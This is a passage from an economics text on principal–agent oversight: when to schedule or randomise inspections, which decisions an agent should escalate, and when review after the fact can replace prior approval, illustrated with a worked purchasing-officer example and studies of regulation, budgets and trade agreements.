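The best timing also depends on what ends the project. *Trust with Evidence* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) models a project that ends with either a breakthrough, which work brings sooner, or a breakdown, which work makes less likely. The principal commits to a plan of inspections that can uncover past idleness, and she ends the project if the agent fails one. Predictable inspections are best for innovation, where the aim is a breakthrough, and random ones are typically best for maintenance, where the aim is to avoid a breakdown.

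In a simple maintenance example, a machine keeps running if its technician looks after it, but has a 50% chance of breaking down in any six months if he neglects it. He would lose his job over a breakdown anyway, so a check threatens him only if it comes first. If the manager checks after exactly six months, she has a 50% chance of catching a negligent technician before the machine breaks down. If she is equally likely to check after three months or nine, the chances are 71% and 35%, which average 53%. Both plans use one check, so the uncertain date deters him more at the same cost.

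Now suppose an engineer is looking for a new process. If he works, he has a 50% chance of finding it in any six months, after which nobody needs to check on him. If he idles, the project goes on. Leaving interest aside, a check deters him from idling equally well whenever it comes. But the manager has a 50% chance of having to pay for a check if she schedules it for six months, and a 53% chance if she picks three or nine months at random. In this case, randomising raises her expected costs without deterring him any more.

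In effect, a technician who neglects the machine dislikes uncertainty about when he will be punished. He loses more from the chance of an early check than he gains from the chance of a late one, because the machine would probably break down before the late check. The manager cannot exploit this with only two possible dates, because once the third month had passed without a check, the technician would know he was safe until the ninth. If she checks at random at a constant rate, he never knows that he is safe for the next few months.

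Choosing the wrong pattern can be expensive. Suppose idling forever would be worth twice as much to the agent as working forever. If the project loses value through delay and the chance of ending twice as fast when the agent works as when it idles, random checks cost 50% more than scheduled ones. If it loses value twice as fast when the agent idles, scheduled checks cost 21% more than random ones.

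These results assume that a check reveals any past idleness, however brief. If it does, and there are no breakthroughs or breakdowns, random and scheduled checks are equally good. Random checks therefore do better in the stock-record example because a check there shows only the present condition of the records. If a dated log shows the manager what the officer neglected in March, the officer gains nothing by tidying up in June, and the manager has less reason to surprise him.

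### When the agent reports his own failures

Sometimes the agent knows that something has gone wrong and can say so. In *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024), the agent tries to comply with a rule, sees whether he has succeeded and reports the result. Effort makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it. The principal can fine him, but she cannot commit to checking.

In the best arrangement she can sustain, she checks at regular intervals while the agent reports that all is well. He pays nothing during this time unless a check shows that he has lied, in which case she imposes the largest possible fine. While he admits a breach, he pays a steady fine and she does not check. He also pays a lump sum when he first admits the breach, and this grows with the time since the last check. The growing lump sum gives an officer who discovers a fault a reason to admit it immediately,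 rather than keep quiet and hope to fix it before the next check.

As in the inspection game, the principal is tempted to skip checks that will find nothing. If she skips a check scheduled for 1 June, the agent notices at once and stops working, which costs her more than the check would have. With random checks, he could not tell whether she had skipped one or none had been due that month. She would also randomise between two dates only if both cost her the same, so she could schedule the check for either one without spending more.

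If she could commit, random checks would be cheaper here too. Achim and Knoepfle suggest that she could commit by having one body plan the checks and another carry them out. Commitment is especially valuable when compliance changes quickly. An isolated check is then weak evidence about the weeks before it, and the cost of a fixed cycle rises without limit, while the cost of random checks falls.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of relying on an agent's reports with too few checks. By 2018, the US aviation regulator was letting Boeing certify nearly all of its own work. Two crashes killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation largely blamed "grossly insufficient oversight".

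### How checks change with trust

A later model by the same two economists has no fines. In *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025), the principal repeatedly decides whether to approve money for an agent, as an aid donor does for a foreign government. She cannot commit in advance to what she will do, and she checks only when she wants to know whether the agent still deserves the money. Each side's actions depend only on her current trust in him, so neither can threaten to punish the other for breaking a pattern.

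Right after a good result, the principal approves everything without looking. The agent takes advantage by making no effort, so her trust declines. Once it has fallen far enough, she starts checking at random. Setting a fixed date for checks would not work, because the agent would try hard just before it, leaving her no reason to check.

After a bad result, the principal stops funding the agent. He may then give up, in which case she never checks again. Or he may work as hard as he can until she trusts him enough to make a check worthwhile, and she then checks at a predictable time. Both outcomes are possible at the same costs, because working benefits him only if she will check, and a check is worthwhile only if he has worked. Communication can help them reach the better outcome, but not when trust is high.

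In this model, every check is followed by a period with no checks, as in the plans that combine effort and information. The US workplace safety agency also leaves at least two years between inspections.

In Ahmadzadeh's model, the principal checks less as the agent builds up a good record. For example, a visa officer must study each file to learn whether the applicant qualifies, but he is biased towards one answer. His wage is fixed, but his employer can check his files, lighten his workload or dismiss him. At first she checks some approvals and some refusals, because a lazy officer could avoid suspicion by giving the answer he dislikes. As checks confirm his work, he has more to lose, so she can check less. Eventually she checks only the answers he favours. If an experienced purchasing officer favours a premium brand, his manager could likewise check only his orders for that brand.

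This policy can be unfair to an honest officer. If his bias is large and he happens to make a long run of favoured decisions that nobody checks, his employer may dismiss him even though every decision was correct.

### Deadlines and midterm reviews

*The Dynamics of Verification when Searching for Quality* (Li and Libgober, 2026) models a relationship that ends with a single choice. A chief executive looks for a company to buy, and in each period he finds one candidate and learns whether it is good. He wants a deal whether or not the company is good, while the board wants a good one and will buy at most one company. The board commits in advance to how often it will pay to verify his claims, and if it catches him lying, it buys nothing.

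If verification is cheap and there is plenty of time, the board should verify less often as a deadline approaches, and at the deadline it should accept any candidate. Suppose a deal in the next period is worth 90% of a deal now. One period before the deadline, an executive with a poor candidate can wait and be certain of getting that 90%. If he lies, he gets the full value unless the board verifies his claim, so a 10% chance of verification is enough to keep him honest. Earlier, he would have to wait longer, so honesty is worth less to him and the board must verify more often.

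The pattern reverses when time is short and a poor company would be worse than none. The board then refuses poor companies even at the end. An executive who has found nothing has less to look forward to with each period, and in the last period he has nothing to lose by lying.

| Periods left | Chance of verification if the board accepts anything at the deadline | Chance of verification if it never accepts a poor company |
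|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 60% |
| 2 | 17% | 69% |
| 1 | 10% | 82% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

Li and Libgober mention Hewlett-Packard, which bought the software firm Autonomy for $11 billion in 2011 and later wrote off $8.8 billion. Shareholders alleged gross negligence over a financial review that reportedly took six hours. Light checking at the end of a search suits a board that prefers a poor deal to no deal, but few shareholders would have that preference for an $11 billion purchase.

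If verification is expensive, the board should begin by randomly rejecting some candidates that the executive calls good, without verifying any. This makes false claims risky. The board starts verifying later, and the chance of verification then falls as before.

*Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines when a principal should hold her only review of a project of fixed length. She can commit to terms in advance, but there is a limit on the bonus she can pay. She learns more from a later review, because effort adds to output in proportion to time, while random variation grows only with the square root of time. A review held four times as late therefore distinguishes work from idleness twice as clearly. But the principal can also reward an agent who did well before the review by setting an easier target for the remaining work, and a late review leaves little work to make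 easier.

A very early review does harm because it provides almost no information. If the principal can pay large bonuses, she should judge the agent only at the end. If bonuses are tightly capped, as in many public-sector jobs, a review partway through can motivate work that no permitted final bonus could. This review needs at most four outcomes: dismissal without pay, a hard target, an easy target, or the full bonus immediately with no further work.

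Announcing a review can also improve decisions made before it. In *Resource Allocation with Midterm Review* (Liu 2026), an agency funds a project over two periods, with a review in between. The researcher knows the project's quality and always wants more money, while the agency wants to match each grant to the quality. The agency commits in advance to how the grants will depend on the researcher's claim about quality and on the review. In the simplest example, quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and that number is also the probability of a good review.

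| Quality the researcher claims | First grant | Second grant after a good review | Second grant after a bad review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

A researcher who claims a higher quality gets more money at first and less later, whatever the review finds. If his true quality is 0.2, he expects a total of 0.88 from either claim, so he gains nothing by exaggerating. The agency can therefore adjust even the first grant to quality. The agency's average squared error is 0.053 before the review and 0.080 after it, even though it knows more by then. The total loss is 0.133, a modest improvement on the 0.139 that would result if the agency ignored his claims and used only the review, once it arrived.

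### Letting inspectors choose in Gujarat

Inspectors may also use their own judgment about where to look. The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat had too few inspectors to visit every factory as often as the rules required, so it chose which ones to visit. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the regulator to test the effect of extra visits to randomly chosen factories.

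The experiment covered 960 highly polluting plants. The researchers randomly assigned 481 to the new regime and kept 479 for comparison, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs field experiments. Each plant in the new regime was certain to be inspected in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another inspection in each later quarter, or about three a year on average. The regulator's own engineers and scientists carried out the inspections.

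The number of inspections at these plants more than doubled, but compliance with the pollution limits rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the extra visits went to the wrong plants, since inspectors found fewer extreme violators on them than on the visits the regulator chose. When the regulator used its own judgment, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year.

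The experiment changed both the number of inspections and how plants were chosen, so the researchers used a model to separate the two effects. They estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, though this figure depends on the model as well as the experiment. They also found that the regulator often missed the worst polluters even when it chose which plants to visit, because it had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and that better measurement would reduce emissions further.

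Targeting may work less well on a purchasing officer, who can learn what looks suspicious. Suppose 50 random checks are enough to deter bribes on 1,000 orders. If the manager used them all on the 100 strangest orders instead, the officer could take bribes on the other 900 without risk. A factory probably can't avoid targeted checks as easily, because it cannot easily move its pollution somewhere that looks cleaner. A manager who worries about both bribes and honest mistakes can set a minimum number of random checks across all orders and aim any further checks at the ones that look wrong.

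### Which placement suits which aim

| What the principal wants | Where to put the checks | When this works |
|---|---|---|
| Steady effort | At random, at a constant rate | She can commit, and the agent could tidy up before a known date |
| Information for her own decisions | On a schedule | The agent would work anyway |
| Effort and information | A quiet period, then at random | She can commit, and she values effort too much to rely on a schedule |
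| A breakthrough | On a schedule | Idleness leaves traces that a check can find |
| No breakdowns | At random | Checks are accurate, or neglect makes a breakdown much more likely |
| Honest reports of failure | On a schedule | She can impose fines but cannot commit to random checks |
| Honest proposals during a long search | Less often as the deadline nears | Checks are cheap, and she will accept anything at the end |
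| Fewer serious violations | Where she suspects them | The agent cannot move his misconduct to cases that look clean |

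## Which decisions should the agent have to escalate?

A manager who checks odd-looking orders has to guess which ones are really odd, but the purchasing officer already knows. Escalation uses his knowledge by letting him start the check. In the running case, he always wants to order 0.12 more than the right amount. Her best rule without checks was a cap of 1.38, which still left most orders too large and a few too small. If he could ask for more and she could verify the need, she could correct both kinds of error, but each verification would cost her something.

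### A rule with checks

Halac and Yared add costly checks to the delegation problem. The principal announces a rule, and the agent decides whether to ask for a check and then picks an action the rule permits. Both want a higher action in a higher case, but the agent is biased towards higher actions, and the principal cannot pay him to choose well. A check costs her φ and reveals the case perfectly. It may also cost the agent αφ, where α is between 0 and 1, for instance because he has to prepare documents.

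The rule comes down to two schedules. One, a(θ), is 1 if she checks case θ and 0 if she doesn't, and the other, y(θ), is the action that follows. She wants the highest average value of

U<sub>P</sub>(θ, y(θ)) − a(θ)φ,

where U<sub>P</sub> is her payoff before the cost of checks. The agent, whose payoff is U<sub>A</sub>, must have no reason to act as if the case were a different one:

U<sub>A</sub>(θ, y(θ)) − a(θ)αφ ≥ U<sub>A</sub>(θ, y(θ′)) for every unchecked case θ′.

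Only unchecked cases appear on the right-hand side because, if he pretends to be in a checked case, the check exposes him and she can refuse the request. He can therefore take an unchecked action in any case, but a checked action only when he needs it.

Under a cap with an escape clause, the agent chooses freely up to the cap. If the right action is between the cap and a second, higher threshold, he must choose the cap. If it is above the threshold, he escalates and gets exactly the right action. Halac and Yared prove that this is the best rule if checks are cheap enough and worth using at all.

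When the principal checks the high cases, she gets the right action in them and can set a lower cap for the others, because the cap no longer has to serve an agent who really needs a lot. If checks are cheap enough, she should also check all the way up to the highest cases. If she let the agent take a still higher action unchecked, he could take it to avoid the check. To prevent this, she would have to set that action so high that agents in the checked cases wouldn't want it. The agents who did take it would then overspend, and this overspending doesn't shrink as checks get cheaper.

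The argument is simpler if the agent always wants as much as he can get. He then takes the highest unchecked action, so freedom below the cap is worth nothing to the principal. Checks are worth most to her where the right action is highest, and a cap with an escape clause is best whenever checks are worth using. The argument is harder for agents like the purchasing officer, who want somewhat too much but not as much as possible.

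### The running case when a check costs 0.01

The manager loses 0.12², or 0.0144, whenever the officer orders what he likes, but only 0.01 when she checks. She therefore has no reason to let him choose freely, but she can avoid some checks by fixing a default order for the lowest cases.

Suppose he escalates whenever the right order is above t. The best default for the remaining cases is their average, (0.5 + t)/2. At the threshold, this default is too small by (t − 0.5)/2. She should set the threshold where the square of that error equals the cost of a check:

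((t − 0.5)/2)² = 0.01, so t = 0.7.

The default is then 0.6. The officer always wants at least 0.62, so he takes the full 0.6 in the unchecked cases. These make up 20% of cases, and her average loss in them is 0.2²/12, or 0.0033. In the other 80%, he escalates and gets exactly the right order, so her only loss is the 0.01 from the check. Her total expected loss is 0.2 × 0.0033 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 0.0087. That is 28% less than under the best cap without checks and 13% less than under full review.

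Full review is never the best rule, however little a check costs. Right orders that are close enough to 0.5 are nearly the same, so using one fixed order for them, without a check, causes a squared error smaller than the cost of a check. The officer's bias doesn't cancel this saving, because the unchecked order is small and he would rather escalate than take it when he needs much more.

He uses the escape clause for four orders out of five, so it is hardly an exception. This happens in the running case because his bias is the same for every order and all right orders are equally likely. A free decision costs either more than a check in every case or less in every case, so the manager wants to give him either no freedom or no escape clause. She could use both freedom and an escape clause if his bias grew with the size of the order. With a bias of 0.05 on small orders and 0.2 on large ones,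 a free decision would cost her 0.0025 and 0.04 respectively. She would then leave the small orders to him and check the largest.

### Checking only the middle

The lowest loss that any cap with an escape clause can achieve here is 0.0087, but a less familiar rule does better. Under this rule, the officer may order either 0.6 or 1.38 without a check, and escalates only when the right order is between 0.7 and 1.26.

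| Rule when a check costs 0.01 | Share of orders checked | Expected loss, including checks |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1.38, no checks | 0% | 0.0121 |
| Full review | 100% | 0.0100 |
| Default of 0.6, escalation above 0.7 | 80% | 0.0087 |
| Escalation between 0.7 and 1.26 only | 56% | 0.0080 |

The manager saves the cost of checking the highest 24% of orders. In that range, the average loss from an order of 1.38 is 0.0048, less than half the cost of a check.

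In return, she has to allow some of the officers she checks to place orders that she knows are too large. When the right order is 1.20, an officer would like 1.32. An unchecked order of 1.38 is only 0.06 more than he wants, while 1.20 would be 0.12 less, so he will escalate only if she promises him at least 1.26. The same happens, to varying degrees, whenever the right order is between 1.14 and 1.26. Per order, she saves 0.0024 on checks but loses 0.0012 on the highest cases and 0.0006 by allowing these larger orders.

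When checks cost more, checking a middle range of orders can reduce the manager's loss even when no escape clause would. If a check costs 0.016, she loses less by letting the officer decide freely than by checking, and she prefers the plain cap of 1.38 to any escape clause. But a slightly improved version of the rule in Halac and Yared's proof cuts her loss from 0.0121 to 0.0108. Under this rule, the officer may order anything up to 0.84, or from 1.32 to 1.38, without a check. He escalates when the right order is between 0.96 and 1.20, which is 24% of cases.

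Most of the benefit comes from orders that the principal never checks. When the right order is 0.80, the agent would like 0.92, but the rule forbids that without a check. The next order he could place unchecked is 1.32, which is far too much, so he settles for 0.84. A gap in the permitted range normally does harm because some agents choose an order beyond it, but here those agents escalate instead.

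In the running case, when a check costs less than 0.0064, no rule with a single band of checks in the middle beats the cap with an escape clause. Halac and Yared's general proof that the cap with an escape clause is best applies only at much lower costs, below about 0.0006 here. They also report that, in other examples, a rule with several separate bands of checks beats all the simpler ones.

### Refusing requests that turn out to be justified

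Both rules require the manager to act against her own interest after a check. Under the escape clause, suppose the right order is 0.65. The officer wants 0.77 and the default gives him 0.6, so he would escalate to get 0.65. Once she had checked and seen that he was right, she would want to grant the request. But raising the order from 0.6 to 0.65 gains her only 0.05², or 0.0025, which is less than the 0.01 the check costs. She therefore has to announce that she will refuse any request when the right order turns out to be between 0.6 and 0.7, so that he doesn't ask.

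If she gives in, he escalates whenever the right order is above 0.6. The unchecked cases then run from 0.5 to 0.6, so the best default for them is 0.55. Once she lowers the default, he escalates everything above 0.55. This continues until she is checking almost every order, at a cost of 0.01.

Halac and Yared examine a principal who cannot resist such revisions. She must carry out a check if the agent asks for one, but once she knows whether he asked and what the check showed, she can change what he is allowed to do. They prove that a cap with an escape clause is then best whenever checks are worth using, even at costs where a fully committed principal would check only the middle. The proof requires a mild extra condition, which the running case meets.

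The middle rule fails because no officer believes the manager's promise to be generous when he escalates. An officer whose right order is 1.20 expects to get only 1.20 if he escalates, so he takes 1.38 unchecked. Everyone whose right order is between 1.14 and 1.38 does the same. Their average right order is 1.26, so the manager wants to cut the unchecked amount to 1.26. Officers with right orders between 1.02 and 1.26 then take that amount, so she wants to cut it again, to 1.14. The high unchecked option keeps falling in this way until it is the same as the low one.

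The rule is still a cap with an escape clause, but its limits change. The agent now decides where escalation begins, because he can always get the right action by asking and only his own cost of asking deters him. If that cost equals the manager's cost of checking, the default in the running case falls to 0.54, he escalates 93% of orders, and her loss is 0.0093. Weak commitment therefore raises her loss by about 0.0006 from the 0.0087 she could otherwise reach.

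A principal in this position may want to make asking harder, as Halac and Yared point out, whereas one with full commitment would put no burden on it. In the running case, paperwork that adds 0.034 to the officer's loss each time he asks would stop exactly the requests she wants to discourage, and her loss would return to 0.0087. But he would still escalate 80% of orders, so the paperwork would add an average of 0.027 per order to his loss. If she had to compensate him for even a twentieth of that, she would do better with full review and escalation without paperwork.

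### Random and imperfect checks

In the model, the principal can check a request or leave it alone, but can't check it with some probability. Halac and Yared explain that without a limit on punishment, random checks would nearly eliminate the problem. The principal could grant whatever the agent said was right and hardly ever check, relying on rare but heavy penalties like Becker's.

Even limited punishments are effective in the running case. Suppose the manager punishes a lie only by placing the worst possible order for the officer, either 0.5 or 1.5. That order is always at least 0.5 away from what he wants, so his loss is at least 0.25. If he asks honestly, he gets 0.12 less than he wants, and his loss is 0.0144. Checking 5.8% of orders is therefore enough to keep him honest, because 0.058 × 0.25 is slightly more than 0.0144. The manager's expected loss is then about 0.0006, less than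 a tenth of her loss under the escape clause.

She may struggle to make this threat believable, since she would have to ruin an order she had just learned how to get right. Halac and Yared add that random rules may be difficult to use in practice because, as with random inspections, it is hard to tell whether she has followed them. An escape clause costs more but leaves less room for dispute, since the officer knows whether he asked and whether he got an answer.

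They also assume that a check always reveals the truth. A check that sometimes finds nothing but never misleads changes the model less than one that can give wrong answers. The principal can still deter false requests if she can punish severely enough, but she must also specify what the agent gets when a check is inconclusive. If checks can give wrong answers, she will sometimes punish an honest request, so the agents who most need to escalate may hesitate. A check that reveals almost nothing is just a burden the agent must bear before he can exceed the cap, like the wasteful paperwork in Amador and Bagwell's model.

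Imperfect evidence also makes commitment more valuable. Earlier studies found that when an agent wants the same thing whatever the facts and can show evidence, the principal gains nothing from being able to commit. *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence* (Silva, 2020) shows that this result holds only if the evidence is perfectly accurate.

The cost of a check may also vary with the size of the request. A large project may need more evidence than a small one, which would favour leaving some large requests unchecked. But a flood or a factory fire is easy to verify, which would favour an escape clause for extreme cases.

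### Escalating what the agent cannot solve

So far, the officer has known the right order and has escalated to get more than the cap allowed. But many people pass a decision up because they don't know what to do. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) explains how an organisation should divide knowledge when its members share the same goal. Production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the unusual or harder ones to specialists.

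This arrangement saves training and experts' time. Teaching everyone to solve every problem would be expensive, and most people would hardly ever use what they learned about rare problems. Experts have limited time, so they shouldn't spend it on routine work. In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey of this research, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) write that the organisation has to decide who knows what, who asks whom, and how many of each kind of worker it needs.

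A simple version shows where the line should fall. Let it cost T to teach the officer to handle one kind of problem, and let every question to an expert cost h in working time. If the problem comes up n times while he holds the job, teaching him costs T and leaving him to ask costs nh. He should learn it if

n > T/h,

and escalate it otherwise.

Suppose he places 1,000 orders, teaching costs 20 per kind of problem, and a question costs 2. He should learn every kind of problem that comes up more than ten times. If half of the orders raise the most common problem, a quarter raise the next, an eighth the next and so on, he should learn the first six and escalate the remaining 1.6% of orders, at a total cost of about 151. Escalating every order without any training would cost 2,000. If he learned ten kinds of problem, he would escalate only one order, but the total would rise to 202.

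Somebody still has to know the answers to the rare problems, and an expert who serves many officers can spread the cost of learning them. The tenth most common problem comes up about once for each officer. In a company with 20 officers, teaching the answer to all of them would cost 400, while teaching it to one expert and having her answer the 20 or so questions would cost about 60.

The best amount of escalation depends on the cost of asking a question relative to the cost of teaching. If the cost of a question halves, the officer should learn only five kinds of problem and escalate 3.1% of orders. If the cost of teaching halves instead, he should learn seven and escalate 0.8%. Better communication therefore makes front-line workers less knowledgeable and gives more influence to the experts they consult. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg use this to explain why, from the late 1980s, American wages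 spread out in the top half of the distribution and drew slightly closer in the bottom half. They note that other explanations, such as computers replacing routine work, are compatible with theirs.

Two studies in their survey provide more direct evidence. In American law firms, Garicano and Hubbard found that more knowledgeable partners worked with more knowledgeable associates and led larger teams, as the theory predicts. Caliendo and co-authors found that when French firms grew, wages at each level changed very differently depending on whether the firm added a layer of management. Both studies support the idea that firms design their hierarchies around knowledge, but neither measures which problems employees escalate or whether they escalate the right ones.

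The theory assumes that people recognise a problem they can't solve. An officer who wrongly thinks he understands an unfamiliar contract will not ask about it, however easy it is to ask. His manager can't rely on his judgment in such cases and has to specify which kinds of order he must escalate.

Bias and ignorance call for different limits. A spending cap stops an officer who wants to spend too much, but it lets through a small order for a chemical he knows nothing about and holds up a large repeat order that he has placed fifty times. If he is both biased and inexperienced, the manager needs a spending cap and a list of unfamiliar kinds of purchase that he must escalate. When he escalates, she only has to verify the facts he gives her to deal with his bias, but to make up for his ignorance she has to know the answer or employ someone who does.

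### Approval limits in practice

Budget rules often combine a cap with an escape clause. Halac and Yared cite surveys from the 1980s in which companies gave division managers a budget limit but let them request more by submitting documents about the project for headquarters to review. A 2012 survey by Budina and co-authors found that many governments had adopted deficit limits with similar provisions, and that the newer rules state more clearly when the exception applies. Until 2010, Germany allowed a temporary departure from its fiscal rule in case of a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". It then changed the condition to natural disasters or unusual emergencies outside the government's control, and required parliament to approve both the departure and a plan to pay off the extra debt.

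These surveys describe what the rules contain, not how well they work. But the German change fits the problem of requests that the principal should refuse but would later like to grant. A government can plausibly call almost any recession a distortion of the economy, but to claim a natural disaster it has to point to one.

Trade agreements offer a closer test, because researchers can observe the caps and the escapes for thousands of products. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) adds an escape clause to the kind of tariff cap that Amador and Bagwell studied. To go above its cap, a government must carry out a costly investigation and show that imports have seriously harmed a domestic industry or are likely to. The agent is the importing country, and the principal is the World Trade Organization's members as a whole.

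The importing country's bias depends on its market power. A large importer can push down the world price of a product by taxing imports, at the expense of foreign exporters, so it wants a higher tariff than is best for all countries together. A small importer has little effect on the price, so it has less reason to want an excessive tariff. Beshkar and Bond predict that small importers will have high tariff caps and set tariffs well below them, while larger ones will have tight caps and use the escape clause more often. The prediction can fail for extremely large countries, which trade too little with the rest of the world for checks to be worthwhile.

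They tested this with data on 114 countries from 1996 to 2009. They measured market power mainly with an estimate of how strongly foreign supply responds to price, and they also used each country's share of world imports of the product. They recorded whether the tariff had ever been below its cap and whether the country had ever adopted a safeguard, an emergency tariff that requires an investigation.

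| Measure of market power | Chance of unused room, low to high market power | Chance of a safeguard, low to high market power |
|---|---|---|
| Response of foreign supply | 81% to 67% | 0.2% to 0.7% |
| Share of world imports | 89% to 59% | 0.05% to 1% |

Low and high market power here mean the 5th and 95th percentiles. Both patterns match the prediction, but they are correlations, and a low cap might itself increase a country's imports and so its measured market power. To address this concern for the level of the caps, Beshkar and Bond used supply and demand conditions in the rest of the world to isolate differences in market power, and again found that countries with more market power had lower caps. They did not repeat this analysis for the use of safeguards.

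The model also helps explain why the harm to the industry has to be serious. An importing country wants to escape whenever the higher tariff is worth more to it than its share of the cost of the investigation. The country ignores the harm to foreign exporters, so it would ask too often. Requiring serious harm rules out the less urgent requests, just as the manager refuses to grant more than the default when the right order is between 0.6 and 0.7.

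Escapes are much rarer in practice than in the running case. Among 106 members of the organization, governments started a safeguard investigation for only 0.39% of products between 1995 and 2010. In 2007, 54% of products had unused room under the cap, but they accounted for only 22% of the value of imports. The rest was mostly in products where the cap left no room, with a smaller share in products that had no cap.

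Companies set similar limits for their salespeople. Lo, Dessein and colleagues (2016), in *Price Delegation and Performance Pay*, surveyed 261 makers of industrial equipment about one salesperson at each. They measured the largest discount from the list price, such as 10%, that this person could offer without a manager's explicit approval.

In their model, the salesperson's bias comes from not knowing what his customer would pay. He earns a share of revenue, so he ignores the cost of making the machine. Suppose the machine costs 20 to make and customers are willing to pay anything from 30 to 100, all values equally likely. Without knowing what his customer would pay, the salesperson maximises expected revenue by asking 50, while the company would want him to ask 60. If he finds out that the customer would pay 80, he asks 80, which is also best for the company. A better-informed salesperson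 therefore needs less supervision. A higher commission can make it safe to trust him further, because he then has more reason to learn about his customers.

The survey results fit this account. Salespeople could offer larger discounts on their own authority if they had been with the company longer, were more able or earned higher commission rates. Weaker evidence suggests that they also had more authority where customers differed more in what they would pay. They had less authority where industry demand fluctuated or technology changed quickly. This may be because, as Lo and colleagues suggest, the company knows more than its salespeople about market and technological trends. Delegation is normally worth more when the right decision is harder to predict, but only if the agent can resolve the uncertainty.

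The survey covered each company only once, so it can't prove that higher commissions cause wider limits. Companies in this industry usually set the commission for a whole sales group and the discount limit for each person, which makes it less likely that the limit determines the commission. The survey also recorded the size of the limits but not how often salespeople asked to exceed them or how many requests managers approved, so it can't directly test whether the limits were set at the right level. Managers did report that they would speak to a salesperson who kept offering high discounts within his limit, so they were also monitoring decisions he didn't have to escalate.

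## When is it enough to keep a record and review it afterwards?

Escalated orders have to wait until the manager has looked at them. The purchasing officer can instead place the order immediately and file his quotes and reasons, so that the manager can read them later and cancel the order if it was a mistake. Good orders then go through without delay, but bad ones stand until she finds them.

### Waiting for approval or undoing mistakes

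Suppose each check costs the manager 1, waiting for her approval costs the company another 2, and the officer gets 2% of orders wrong. Approving every order beforehand then costs 3 per order. If a mistake found later costs 50, including the harm it does and the expense of undoing it, reviewing every record afterwards costs 1 + 0.02 × 50, or 2 per order. If the mistake costs 500, reviewing afterwards costs 11 per order, so approving beforehand is much cheaper.

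In general, let c be the cost of a check, d the cost of the delay, p the error rate and L the cost of a mistake found later. Approval costs c + d and later review costs c + pL, so later review is cheaper if

pL < d.

The cost of the check doesn't affect the comparison because she pays it either way. In the example, the two arrangements cost the same when L is d/p, or 100. Approval delays every order, but only the wrong ones have to be undone, so the case for later review is stronger when the officer is more reliable. With an error rate of 0.2%, approval would be worthwhile only if a mistake cost more than 1,000.

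L depends on how soon the manager reads the records and how easily she can cancel the order. If a wrong order does harm of 10 a day and costs 20 to cancel, L is 50 after three days and 100 after eight. She can rely on the records if she reads them weekly, but if she reads them monthly she should approve the orders first.

Later review is better than plain delegation only if p(H − L) is more than c, where H is the harm from a mistake that nobody ever corrects. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as a payment to a fraudster who has disappeared. For these, L equals H, so later review does not reduce the harm.

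| Cost per order | Mistake costs 50 if found later, 400 if never found | Mistake costs 500 and nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 8 | 10 |
| Review of every record afterwards | 2 | 11 |
| Approval beforehand | 3 | 3 |

Reading the records of irreversible decisions can still pay if it deters misconduct or helps to prevent the next mistake.

The calculation assumes that approval catches every mistake, but some facts emerge only after the order has gone out. For example, nobody can tell from a quote whether a new supplier will deliver late. If approval catches half of the mistakes and the rest turn up later at the same cost as before, the break-even value of L rises from 100 to 200. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study a regulator that learns more about the harm from an activity only after somebody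 has undertaken it, when undoing it is costly. They find that the regulator should sometimes commit not to re-examine the activity.

Approval and later review can also be combined. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022) model an activity that is tested before adoption and withdrawn if enough bad news arrives afterwards. They conclude that regulators who require authorization should grant it leniently, which they note is consistent with practice in product safety and antitrust.

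How much is lost to delay may depend on who gives the approval. Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, shows that a regulator whom others will judge in hindsight limits or delays approvals even when she is not waiting for new information. A manager who gets blamed for every bad order she signs, but gets no credit for signing good ones quickly, has the same reason to hesitate.

### Overruling the agent only when it matters

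The manager may find a mistake and still let it stand, because undoing it would cost more than it saves. Aghion and Tirole use the term "contingent delegation" for an arrangement in which the agent acts without prior approval and the manager can later stop him at a high cost. In their example, the manager's favourite project is worth either a little or a lot to her, and reversing the agent's choice costs more than the lower value but less than the higher one. She therefore overrules him only when the project is worth a lot to her.

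Suppose the manager's favourite supplier is worth 20 to her on a small purchase and 100 on a large one. Both sizes are equally likely, and cancelling an order costs 40. The officer has the same favourite half of the time, and otherwise his favourite is worth nothing to her. His favourite is worth 1 to him, and any other supplier is worth nothing to him. The manager has a 50% chance of knowing all about the suppliers, and knowing about them with probability e costs the officer e²/2, as in the earlier example about initiative.

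If he doesn't search, her choice brings him 0.25 on average. If he does, he gets 1 unless she overrules him. Under prior approval she overrules him 25% of the time, so searching gains him 0.5 on average. She overrules him 12.5% of the time under contingent delegation, and she never does under full delegation.

| Arrangement | When the manager replaces his choice | Officer's initiative (e) | Manager's expected gain |
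|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Whenever she knows a better one | 0.50 | 37.5 |
| Contingent delegation | Only on large purchases | 0.63 | 34.7 |
| Full delegation | Never | 0.75 | 30.0 |

Contingent delegation lies between the other two in both control and initiative. Prior approval looks best in the table, which doesn't count the cost of delay. If waiting for approval cost 4 per purchase, the manager would be left with 33.5 and should let the officer act first.

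Lowering the cost of cancelling orders doesn't always help her. If cancelling costs 21, he can trust her to leave small purchases alone, and she can expect 36.2. If it costs 19, she overrules him on those as well, so his initiative falls to 0.5 and she can expect only 35.1.

Aghion and Tirole see the same arrangement in politics and finance. A president can make certain decisions alone but may lose that authority through impeachment, and a management team may lose control of a company after a takeover. Part of the cost of taking back control may be money paid to someone, such as severance for the departing managers, rather than a waste of resources.

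### Reviewing the record when results are poor

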